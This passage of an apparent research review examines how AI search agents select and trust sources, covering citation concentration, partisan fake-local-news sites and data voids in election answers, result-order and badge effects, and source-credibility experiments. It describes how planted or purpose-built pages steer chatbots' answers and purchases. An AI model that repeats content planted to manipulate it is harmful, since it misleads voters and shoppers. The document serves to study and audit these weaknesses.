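| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Perplexity's citations appear more concentrated than Google's when measured by the Gini coefficient, but its top 20 outlets received a smaller share of citations than Google's top 20. Perplexity's coefficient is higher because it cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice. For an agent that opens one or two pages, the share of the top outlets is probably the more useful measure.

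Licensing deals may explain some of the concentration in OpenAI's citations. A Poynter journalist ran election searches on ChatGPT on 1 November 2024 and found that only 32 of the first 100 links came from publishers without an OpenAI deal (Poynter, 2024). Two Florida newspapers that were suing OpenAI were among the local papers largely missing from the results. However, Reuters was among the publishers without a deal, so deals cannot explain why OpenAI's models cited it most.

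The political lean is harder to interpret. Yang scored outlets by who shared them on Twitter, much as Robertson, Jiang and colleagues did. The method works poorly for foreign sites. The Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC both count as left-leaning, although their scores reflect only the Americans who shared them. But *The New York Times* and CNN count as centrist, so a stricter definition of the centre would make the lean look larger.

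The study also has no baseline for how much news left- and right-leaning outlets published on the topics people asked about. Much of the lean could come from the supply of news, as it did in Google's Top Stories, but right-leaning outlets received so few citations that supply may not fully explain it. Most of the questions were not about politics, so the results are weak evidence of how these systems choose sources for contested political questions.

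The quality figures are more reassuring, although the ratings covered only 80.8% of the news citations. The figures also include only recognised news outlets, so they would leave out a new partisan website that nobody has yet listed as one.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political lean nor the quality of the outlets had a detectable effect on which answer users chose, but users chose longer answers more often. Training models on these choices would therefore provide little signal for correcting a skewed set of sources.

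### Partisan sites that look like local news

Partisan groups in the United States run websites that look like local newspapers, which critics call "pink slime". Before the November 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite these websites. Its analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, asked seven chatbots related election questions and published the results in *Politico* on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer labelled a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers mentioned no source except a partisan site.

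ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 (29.2%). Claude cited them in 12, and the five-answer difference between it and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard also designed the questions around 12 particular sites, so the 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, which could explain the difference even if the chatbots had no political preference. Counting each side's articles on the races would help test this.

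NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But journalists at two news organisations found similar behaviour the following month. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited at least one article from the *Beacon*'s network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected.

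The other test, by *The Washington Post*, concerned a voter guide called the Ballot Brief. Werdmuller (2026) describes in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* how one man controls the site and built it with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established guides from non-profit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

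These cases show how easily someone can influence an answer when few other pages address the question. *The New York Times* is unlikely to have compared the affordability plans of House candidates in western Michigan, but the *Kalamazoo Beacon* had, in effect, written the page that matched the query. Researchers call such a gap in credible information a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots that cited Kremlin-linked websites, found that data voids could explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation of the models. In the US cases the two explanations overlap, because the sites' creators seem to have targeted the gaps.

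A data void does not always lead to such citations. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network that ChatGPT cited. Google may rank the sites lower, or its models may retrieve them but not use them. The cause of the change in Claude's citations is also unclear. The Ballot Brief may have risen in the search results between the two rounds, which would make the change an inherited bias, but the published figures do not include the results that Claude received.

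### Whether local sources make better answers

An answer from international or official sources may be more accurate than one from local news, though these audits treat a lack of genuine local news as a defect. Reuters and the Associated Press have experienced reporters in many countries. Where a government controls or threatens the local press, foreign outlets may publish what domestic ones cannot. Favouring local sources automatically is also risky, since a search system that gave extra weight to Michigan news sites might have ranked the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, one of the fake local newspapers, higher.

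Local sources can also be at a disadvantage because of their language. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models answered questions from news articles in several languages. Accuracy was 61.6% when the articles had been translated into English and 57.6% when they had not. If current models still have this weakness, an agent might answer less accurately from a Portuguese article than from an equally good English one.

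Local sources are useful because they often contain facts nobody else has published. An international news agency will rarely report on a town's water contract or a school board vote. Official sources are sometimes local too. A state election office is the best authority on its own registration deadline, so States United's *AI and Elections* tested whether ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official website. But an election office is a much less independent source on whether it ran the last election well. The better source depends on the question, so a single target for the share of local news would not suit every question.

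Two tests found errors in chatbots' answers about news and elections, but neither shows whether more local sources would have prevented them. In the first, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers thus seem to have failed for bias or sourcing alone. Werdmuller's *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes the second test, which used 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election. An average of 44.4% of the answers were at least partly wrong.

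An answer can also use a weak source responsibly, and an audit that only counts sources would miss this. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

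An experiment could compare local and international sources by giving the same model only local articles on an event, only international ones, or a mixture, keeping the number and order of articles the same. People who know the country would check the answers for errors and important omissions without knowing which articles the model had received. The events should range from national elections to municipal disputes, and the countries from those with a free press to those without one. If international articles produced equally accurate and complete answers even on municipal disputes, the shortage of local news would matter much less for users. If they produced more omissions on municipal disputes but fewer errors in countries with a controlled press, an agent should choose its sources according to the event and the country.

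Accurate reports can still differ in emphasis. If workers strike at a Chilean copper mine, a foreign business newspaper might concentrate on the price of copper, and a local one on the workers' complaints about dust and water. An agent that read only the foreign report would probably give a Chilean user a poor account of why the strike began.

Kerche and colleagues warn that AI search could send fewer people to domestic news sites and reduce their income from advertising and subscriptions. If some of those sites then closed, today's bias in selecting sources would lead to a gap in coverage, leaving later agents with fewer local reports to find.

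## Experiments that change an agent's search results

Audits record which sources a system returned or cited, but they cannot show how its answer would have changed with different search results. Researchers can test this by keeping the model and the question fixed and altering the results. Most have altered the order to look for a position effect, which is a change in what an agent opens, chooses or concludes when the same item moves up or down the list. Others have changed the search provider, put the correct page where the agent would see it, or switched search on and off.

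### Swapping a right and a wrong document

In the most detailed test of order, Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page of results. They generated 200 small fictional worlds, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each world had about 20 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. In one world, the question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named the correct person, Ines Ashdown; two named Maren Morrow; and 15 were irrelevant.

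The agent had one tool for searching and another for opening documents. Its first search always returned the same three documents: one naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow and an irrelevant one. The snippets were nine words long and, in this world, broke off after the director's first name. In one run the Morrow document came first and the Ashdown document second, and in the other the order was reversed. The agent had to answer after at most three tool calls, enough to search once and open the Ashdown and Morrow documents.

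The table shows how much more often each model gave the wrong name when the wrong document came first. The last two columns cover only the trials with the wrong document first.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers (points) | Trials with no choice | Wrong after opening the correct document | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
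| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, showed a rise of 9.6 points, but it returned so many empty answers that the true effect could be negative.

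These are large effects, but the agents had little other evidence to use. The first page held one document for each name, and the documents' wording gave almost no clue about which to trust. When Xiao and Yu asked Haiku 4.5 to sort such pairs of texts into two classes, it was right 59% of the time, not far above chance. Declining to choose was therefore sensible, and several models did so in most trials.

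GLM-5 has the smallest effect in the table mainly because it rarely chose a name. The published rates imply that when it did choose, it nearly always took the first name. At least 15 of its 17 choices were wrong when the wrong document came first, compared with at most one of 27 when the correct document came first. Order would probably matter less in a search where one page was plainly better than the other.

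The order of the documents hardly mattered when Xiao and Yu removed the tools and put all the relevant documents into the model's input. When a wrong document came first, only Qwen3-Next gave the wrong name detectably more often, by 7.5 percentage points. For the other nine models, they could rule out a difference of more than five points.

Searching may not be the only reason for this contrast. The full-text version included all five relevant documents, three of which supported the correct name, while the first page of search results was evenly split. Document order may also have had a small effect that doesn't show up in the number of wrong answers. With all the text supplied, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 141 correct answers out of 200 when a correct document came first and 125 when a wrong one did, because it declined to choose more often in the second case.

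### Failing to open the correct document, or opening it and still erring

When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong name in those 58. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax opened the correct document in over 90% of trials but still gave the wrong name about two-thirds of the time. Across the nine models in the table, roughly 70% of the wrong answers came after the agent had opened the correct document.

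Developers might help Opus 5 by making it open more results, but this would do little for Sol. However, the agents chose what to open, so the trials in which Opus 5 opened the correct document may have differed from the others. Its perfect record in those 58 trials therefore does not prove that opening the document prevented the error. Even an agent that opened nothing had seen part of each name in the snippets.

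A misleading first page would matter less if agents kept searching until they found something better. In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu gave an agent 12 tool calls and biased its first five searches towards documents that led to a dead end, after which the search tool worked normally. Opus 5 reached a normal search in 99.5% of trials, MiniMax in 83% and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Most agents that got that far found documents on the productive route. Models such as Qwen3-Next failed mainly because they stopped, or used up their calls, before the results improved.

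### One agent with three search providers

Switching search providers changes at once which pages an agent sees, their order and the length of the snippets. Selvam and Ghosh gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard factual questions with each of three providers, Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl, and the same tool for opening pages. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged whether each result the agent had seen contained enough evidence to answer the question.

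| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Enough evidence visible before opening a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Enough evidence only after opening a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Enough evidence anywhere in the first search's results | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Enough evidence in the first search's top result | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Average length of the search results per question (tokens) | 8,968 | 5,928 | 3,028 |

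The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave and 26 with Firecrawl, but it saw enough evidence on 33 questions with Brave and only 19 with Firecrawl. With Brave, it must therefore have failed on at least eight questions despite seeing enough evidence. With Firecrawl, at least seven correct answers came without any single result that Kimi judged sufficient. The agent may have remembered those answers, pieced them together from several partial clues or guessed. Kimi may also have missed some evidence, although its labels matched a human check in 94% of clear cases.

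In one failure with Brave, the agent was asked about a continuous border and missed relevant evidence in its search results. The top result favoured the border between Canada and the United States, while snippets further down kept the word "continuous" and named Kazakhstan and Russia. The agent gave the answer from the top result. This is consistent with a position effect, but a single case cannot show that position caused the error.

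The agent also answered different questions correctly with different providers. It got 10 right with all three, 12 with only two and 22 with only one. That makes 44 questions it answered correctly with at least one provider, compared with 26 for the best single provider. A developer could not expect to gain all 18 extra questions, because nobody knows in advance which provider will work. Selvam and Ghosh ran each provider only once. The agent would probably have got some different questions right on a second run with the same provider, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from the providers.

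No provider was best on every measure. Brave led in visible evidence, possibly because it returned about three times as much text as Firecrawl. Per 1,000 tokens, Firecrawl supplied enough evidence on more questions than Brave did. Tavily was the most likely to have enough evidence in its top result. An agent that reads every snippet might do better with Brave, while one that opens only the first page might do better with Tavily.

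The researchers could count errors because these questions had known answers. On a contested question, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, two search providers could lead an agent to different conclusions without either being plainly wrong. Equal scores on factual questions are therefore weak evidence that providers can be swapped safely on disputed ones.

### Two studies that found little effect of position

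Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found that the rank of planted pages had no significant effect on the recommendations of an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. Each search returned up to ten results, including three pages the team had written to promote a product or service. The agent recommended that product or service in 77.3% of cases when these pages were at the top, 63.6% when they were in the middle and 76.7% when they were at the bottom. In a second version, where the planted pages cited each other, the figures were 69.0%, 64.3% and 65.1%.

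The other contrary result comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Agents saw 48 song titles in random order and had to pick four whose lyrics they wanted to read. Most of the 13 models picked about equally from all parts of the list. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured titles near the top. People in a 2006 experiment with a similar list favoured the top much more strongly, but they were choosing songs to listen to and could sample as many as they liked.

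A small sample could explain the result for Gemini. With 44 queries at each position, the margin of error on a difference between two positions is about 19 percentage points. The test could easily have missed an effect as large as those Xiao and Yu found for GLM-5, Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5, though probably not one as large as MiniMax's. In the much larger song experiment, each model made 5,760 choices from lists without popularity information, or about 120 per position, so any strong preference for the top should have shown up.

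Document length does not seem to explain why the studies' results differ. Xiao and Yu found strong effects with documents of about 17 words, while the other two studies found little effect with shorter texts (song titles) and much longer ones (web pages). However, none of the three studies varied length alone, so it could still matter.

A tight search budget can make result order more important for some models, but it explains at most part of the disagreement. An earlier version of Xiao and Yu's experiment allowed agents to exceed the three-call limit by sending several calls at once. When Xiao and Yu enforced the limit on every call, the position effect for Opus 5 rose from 7 to 36 points. For the other nine models, the effect was already substantial under the looser limit and changed by eight points or less.

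The studies also differ in what the order of results could influence. In Xiao and Yu's search task, order could affect which of two conflicting documents the agent read first, and the evidence on the first page was evenly balanced. The Gemini agent received three pages that supported the same recommendation, wherever they ranked. About 70% of the ordinary results came with page text, so it had little need to choose what to open. The song agents could see every title and had to choose exactly four. Order may therefore matter most when an agent reads a few pages one at a time and the evidence is nearly balanced. Many web-browsing agents read pages this way, including the one that Selvam and Ghosh tested.

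This explanation fits Opus 5 well, since its errors came when it did not open the correct document. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because Sol usually opened the correct document and the order of the results still influenced it. Researchers could test the explanation by attaching the full text to each result in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds and changing nothing else. If the position effect disappeared, the need to open documents would be the likely cause. If it remained, the balance of evidence or the habit of trusting the first result would be a more plausible cause.

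The song experiment also shows that a model can ignore position and still follow another cue in the list. When the researchers listed the songs in random order but showed how many earlier agents had recommended each one, the models chose very differently from how they had chosen independently. By one measure, the shift was about nine times as large as in the human data. Web search results rarely show such counts, but shopping pages often do.

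### Position on shopping pages

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how a product's place in a grid, price, rating and badges affect whether an AI agent chooses it. In the estimates dated August 2025, being in the top row added 0.344 to a product's score, and each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the price lowered the score by 2.190. Cutting the price by 14.5% would therefore have had the same effect as moving to the top row, because −2.190 × ln(0.855) = 0.34. The same calculation for each set of instructions gives the following values.

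| Instructions to the agent | Value of being in the top row | Value of an "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Default, August 2025 | 15% price cut | 58% price cut |
| Default, September 2025 | 29% price cut | 67% price cut |
| Ignore position, September 2025 | 19% price cut | 52% price cut |
| Ignore position and prioritise price, September 2025 | 3% price rise | 4% price cut |

Telling the agent to ignore position reduced the top row's advantage but did not remove it. Also telling it to put price first turned that advantage into a slight disadvantage, and price then outweighed nearly everything else. The price instruction would not suit a user who also cares about quality.

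Position in a grid is also more complicated than rank in a list. With the default instructions, products in the second column did worst, as if they cost about 40% more than the same products in the last column. An auditor who tested only the top left corner of the page would miss the difference between columns. The "Overall Pick" badge mattered more than any position, so a shop could influence an agent's purchases without reordering its products.

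In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) had a model choose which three of 7 to 10 web results to cite for each of 90 shopping queries. Smirnov, of the company E-AI.Solutions, ran every query seven times. One run shuffled the complete results, and another shuffled only the web addresses, leaving each title with its snippet. The others used the original list or changed the instructions, the model or the amount of randomness.

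For 48 of the 90 queries, the model cited the same snippet in all seven runs. If it had picked three of seven results at random each time, we would expect this for only about two queries. The content of a result therefore often outweighed its position. But Smirnov reports only the total over all seven runs, so we can't tell whether shuffling the addresses had a separate effect. Smirnov also did each shuffle only once per query, and a result could have landed near its old position by chance.

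Smirnov interprets the repeated choices as evidence that models have citation biases, but they could equally show that some results were better. For the query "starbucks gift cards 10", the model cited pages from Best Buy and Amazon in all seven runs and Starbucks' own page in two. Smirnov sees this as a preference for resellers over brands. But the Starbucks snippet was mostly the phrase "Carousel content with 3 slides" repeated, which is a good reason not to cite it.

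### Putting the correct page first

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tested whether moving the correct page to the top of the results would fix many of an agent's errors, as it would if agents simply followed the ranking. Qwen3.5 was given 25 difficult questions and Nemotron 26, all of which the model had earlier answered wrongly from memory. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. In half of the runs, the conversation also contained the model's earlier wrong answer as a tentative guess. The researchers either left the search unchanged, put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, or placed the decisive passages directly in the model's input.

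When the correct page was at the top of the results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs, compared with 8% to 32% in ordinary searches. An agent that simply followed the rankings would have done so much more often. The table gives the change in accuracy from ordinary search, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Change | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Correct page at the top | +22 points (6 to 38) | +10 points (−4 to 25) |
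| Decisive passages in the input | +57 points (43 to 70) | +26 points (10 to 42) |

A better ranking clearly helped Qwen3.5, but Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. Both models improved more when they received the passages directly. Even with the evidence in its input from the start, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

Xiao and Yu's agents, by contrast, mostly opened the correct document even when it came second. The snippets they saw almost gave away the answer, and they had only three results to choose from. The questions in the experiment above needed several steps of reasoning, so the title and preview of the correct page may not have looked relevant in the first search. Position effects measured on simple factual lookups may therefore not apply to harder research.

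Returning more results did not help much either. In a separate comparison with 100 questions and a wrong hint, the researchers raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20. The share of answer-containing documents that the agents' searches found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6. The agents did not open the correct pages any more often.

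An agent can also miss the correct page because of the query it chooses. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion reduced the share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned evidence for the correct answer from 76% to 20.5%, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, and the keyword-matching search tool returned documents about that person. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

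Telling Luna to look for evidence against its leading answer raised its accuracy by 30 points. The same instruction lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence.

### Switching search on and off

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with and without search. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now old model. They used one-shot retrieval, and Google's software turned each prompt into a search.

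Search improved the model's knowledge of everyday life in different countries. On multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. One question asked for the country's most popular sports team. The model chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee. Search also improved its scores on questions about which behaviour is acceptable in different countries.

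Web search made Gemini more likely to choose stereotyped answers in a test of about 4,600 questions. One question described a person only as "a fighter" and asked whether they were Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model said it was unsure. Gemini did best without any added text and significantly worse with web search.

The researchers suggest that web pages reinforced the stereotypes. A search for "fighter" and four nationalities is likely to find pages that connect one of them with fighting, much as a search for a false story can find pages that repeat it. Alternatively, search results of any kind might make a model less likely to answer that it is unsure. Gemini still did relatively well when given text from the team's own cultural database, which included a collection of stereotypes. This is some evidence against the second explanation,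 but it is inconclusive because the database search may often have returned nothing relevant.

Gemini wrote stories set in ten countries, with and without search, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. The average ratings for the two groups of stories did not differ significantly. Some of the stories written with search mentioned more local dishes and games, but sometimes the model summarised information instead of telling a story, and raters gave those stories lower scores.

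Comparing answers with and without search shows the effect of the whole search step, including the query, the choice of pages and the way the software inserted the text, but it cannot show which of these produced the stereotyped answers. To test whether the model inherited the bias from the pages, researchers could keep search on and replace the pages that repeat a stereotype with equally relevant pages that do not. If the model then went back to saying it was unsure, the content of the pages would be the cause.

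## Experiments on which sources people and models believe

An agent that finds two pages with conflicting answers has to pick one, report both or decline to choose. Xiao and Yu showed that the order of the pages can affect this decision. The publisher's name and the number of times a claim appears can also affect it. Psychologists tested how an author's name affects readers long before the web existed, and researchers have since adapted some of their methods to language models.

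### How people judge a source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some copies of the submarine article named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the source, and others named the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94% of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

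Across the four topics, articles with a trusted name moved opinion towards their conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% for articles with a distrusted name. Students learned about as many facts either way, so the name mainly affected what they accepted. The main analysis covered only 61 students, and the gap between trusted and distrusted names varied by topic, from 36 percentage points for submarines to slightly negative for the future of cinemas.

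Over the next four weeks, the students came to accept more of the material they had at first discounted. Hovland and Weiss found that people tended to separate what they had read from who had written it. An agent might have a similar problem if it condenses its notes during a long search, keeping a claim but dropping its source.

*Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) distinguishes four kinds of credibility. The paper is about computer products, but the distinctions also apply to web pages.

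| Kind of credibility | Basis for the judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions | Expecting a statistics office to be accurate |
| Reputed | What third parties report | A prize, a title or a link from another site |
| Surface | Simple inspection | A professional-looking page |
| Experienced | First-hand experience | A site that has been right before |

An agent that reads only extracted text cannot see a page's design, and one without memory between tasks has no experience of a site beyond what the model learned in training. An agent with both limits must therefore rely mostly on presumed and reputed credibility.

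Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 historians, 25 undergraduates and 10 professional fact-checkers judge websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers soon left the page and searched for what others said about the publisher, a practice called lateral reading. They reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

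An agent could read laterally with one extra search. But agents that make few searches and open few pages have little opportunity to check publishers. Lateral reading also depends on the search engine, because the pages about a publisher come from the same index and ranking as the publisher's own page.

### Relevance and signs of reliability

Early experiments suggested that models paid little attention to the signs of reliability that people use. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", showing each pair in both orders, and recorded which passage its answer agreed with. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

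The researchers then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a more objective tone left its win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Similarity between the passage and the question also predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4.

These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models tested included Llama 2 and the first Claude Instant. A model wrote the added references, so they probably contributed no real evidence, and a careful human reader might have ignored them too. Because Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, the models could not take the publisher into account. Later experiments that name the source show that it affects models' answers.

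### Conflicting facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Each pair consisted of two tables about a fictional person, building, event or other subject, identical except for one value. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between the two dates.

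The sources, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and a social media user called @AthleticRecess3286, were also fictional. A preference for the registry therefore had to come from what the model had learned about registries and social media users in general, rather than from the reputation of a real organisation.

The team measured how far the probability of an answer changed when the prompt named the sources. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so they first rescaled the probabilities of answers A and B to add up to 1:

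P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

The source preference for one pair is then

SP = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model sees the 1986 table first, with no sources, and assigns a probability of 0.48 to 1986 and 0.32 to 1987. The rescaled probability of 1986 is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. The researchers then credit the 1986 table to the registry and the 1987 table to the social media user, and repeat the test with the tables in the opposite order.

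| Table shown first | Probability of 1986, no sources | Probability of 1986, sources named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1987 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The average change is +0.11, a preference of 11 percentage points for the registry. This model also favours whichever table comes first, so if the researchers had looked only at the 0.72, they would have mistaken part of that effect for trust in the registry.

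All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both types of individual. Rewording the instructions or letting the models answer that the question could not be settled did not change the order.

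That last option was correct because nothing in the prompt showed which table was right. Yet with no sources named, eight of the models gave the option an average probability below 10%. Several of the newer models that Xiao and Yu tested declined to choose in most trials, so this weakness may be less common now.

All the models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. When the researchers kept the numbers but relabelled circulation as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models were responding to popularity rather than to large numbers. Most models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject. If models with web search behave similarly, distrust of local newspapers is unlikely to explain why AI search returned less domestic news to local users in Latin America.

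The order of preference seems sensible for dates of birth, which registries are well placed to record. It would be less suitable for judging whether a government had handled a strike fairly. The experiment covered only factual details presented in English-language tables, so it cannot show whether models adjust their preferences for such questions.

### Repeating a weak source

Repetition could reverse the models' preference for government sources. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government body against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the claim in three ways. The results table shows how far each presentation moved the models' preference on average, compared with a single social media source.

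| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

Every model favoured the social media claim when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government source. They were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text and much less to how many people supported the claim.

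This is backwards, because repeating a statement adds no evidence, while a second independent witness does. People similarly judge a statement to be more accurate after hearing it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repetition had an even stronger effect on the models when neither claim had a source, so the source still had some influence.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers therefore trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to reduce

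L = 0.2 × D(teacher, single; student, single) + 0.8 × D(teacher, single; student, repeated).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. "Single" means that each table appears once, and "repeated" means that one of them appears twice. The first term keeps the student close to the original model in ordinary cases. The second penalises the student when repetition changes its answer.

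The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points (a 79.2% reduction) when a claim from a government source competed with a claim with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Training used only newspapers and named people, so the method also worked for kinds of source that were not in the training data. But the test used the same kind of tables and exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method would also help with ordinary web pages.

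### Stated and acted trust

Asking a model which sources it trusts may not reveal which ones it favors in practice. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences between source types with the preferences shown by their choices between conflicting facts. They tested 15 pairs of source types on 13 models, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the two preferences had the same direction, but the stated one was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, about a fifth, both preferences were significant but had opposite directions.

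Some models reversed their preferences when asked directly, and most of these reversals involved models that had behaved differently from the rest. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models that favoured facts from young people over facts from old people, but both reversed this when asked. Asking directly therefore made the models seem more alike than they were, which could lead an auditor to miss the unusual ones.

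Other experiments also found that models' stated judgments of sources can differ from their choices. In Wan and colleagues' study, models' ratings of a passage's convincingness had little correlation with how often it swayed their answers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 Mini favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between articles. An auditor can use stated trust to decide what to test, but would still need to observe the agent's choices in a task close to its real use.

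### Real news outlets

With real outlets, a model may draw on what it has learned about each one. Khan and colleagues tested this with 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. The model chose one of three articles, sometimes with the outlets' names hidden or swapped.

Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlet names noticeably changed which articles they chose. They chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Part of their apparent political lean was therefore a response to the source rather than to the article's argument. Smaller models had weaker preferences. Telling models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger.

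Models with strong preferences tended to rank outlets in a similar order, so switching models might not give a user a different selection. The team did not establish where the preferences come from. Fox News ranked low even though its name often appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text, so how often a name appears near that phrase did not explain them. The experiment also does not show that the preferences are unjustified, because some outlets do have higher standards than others.

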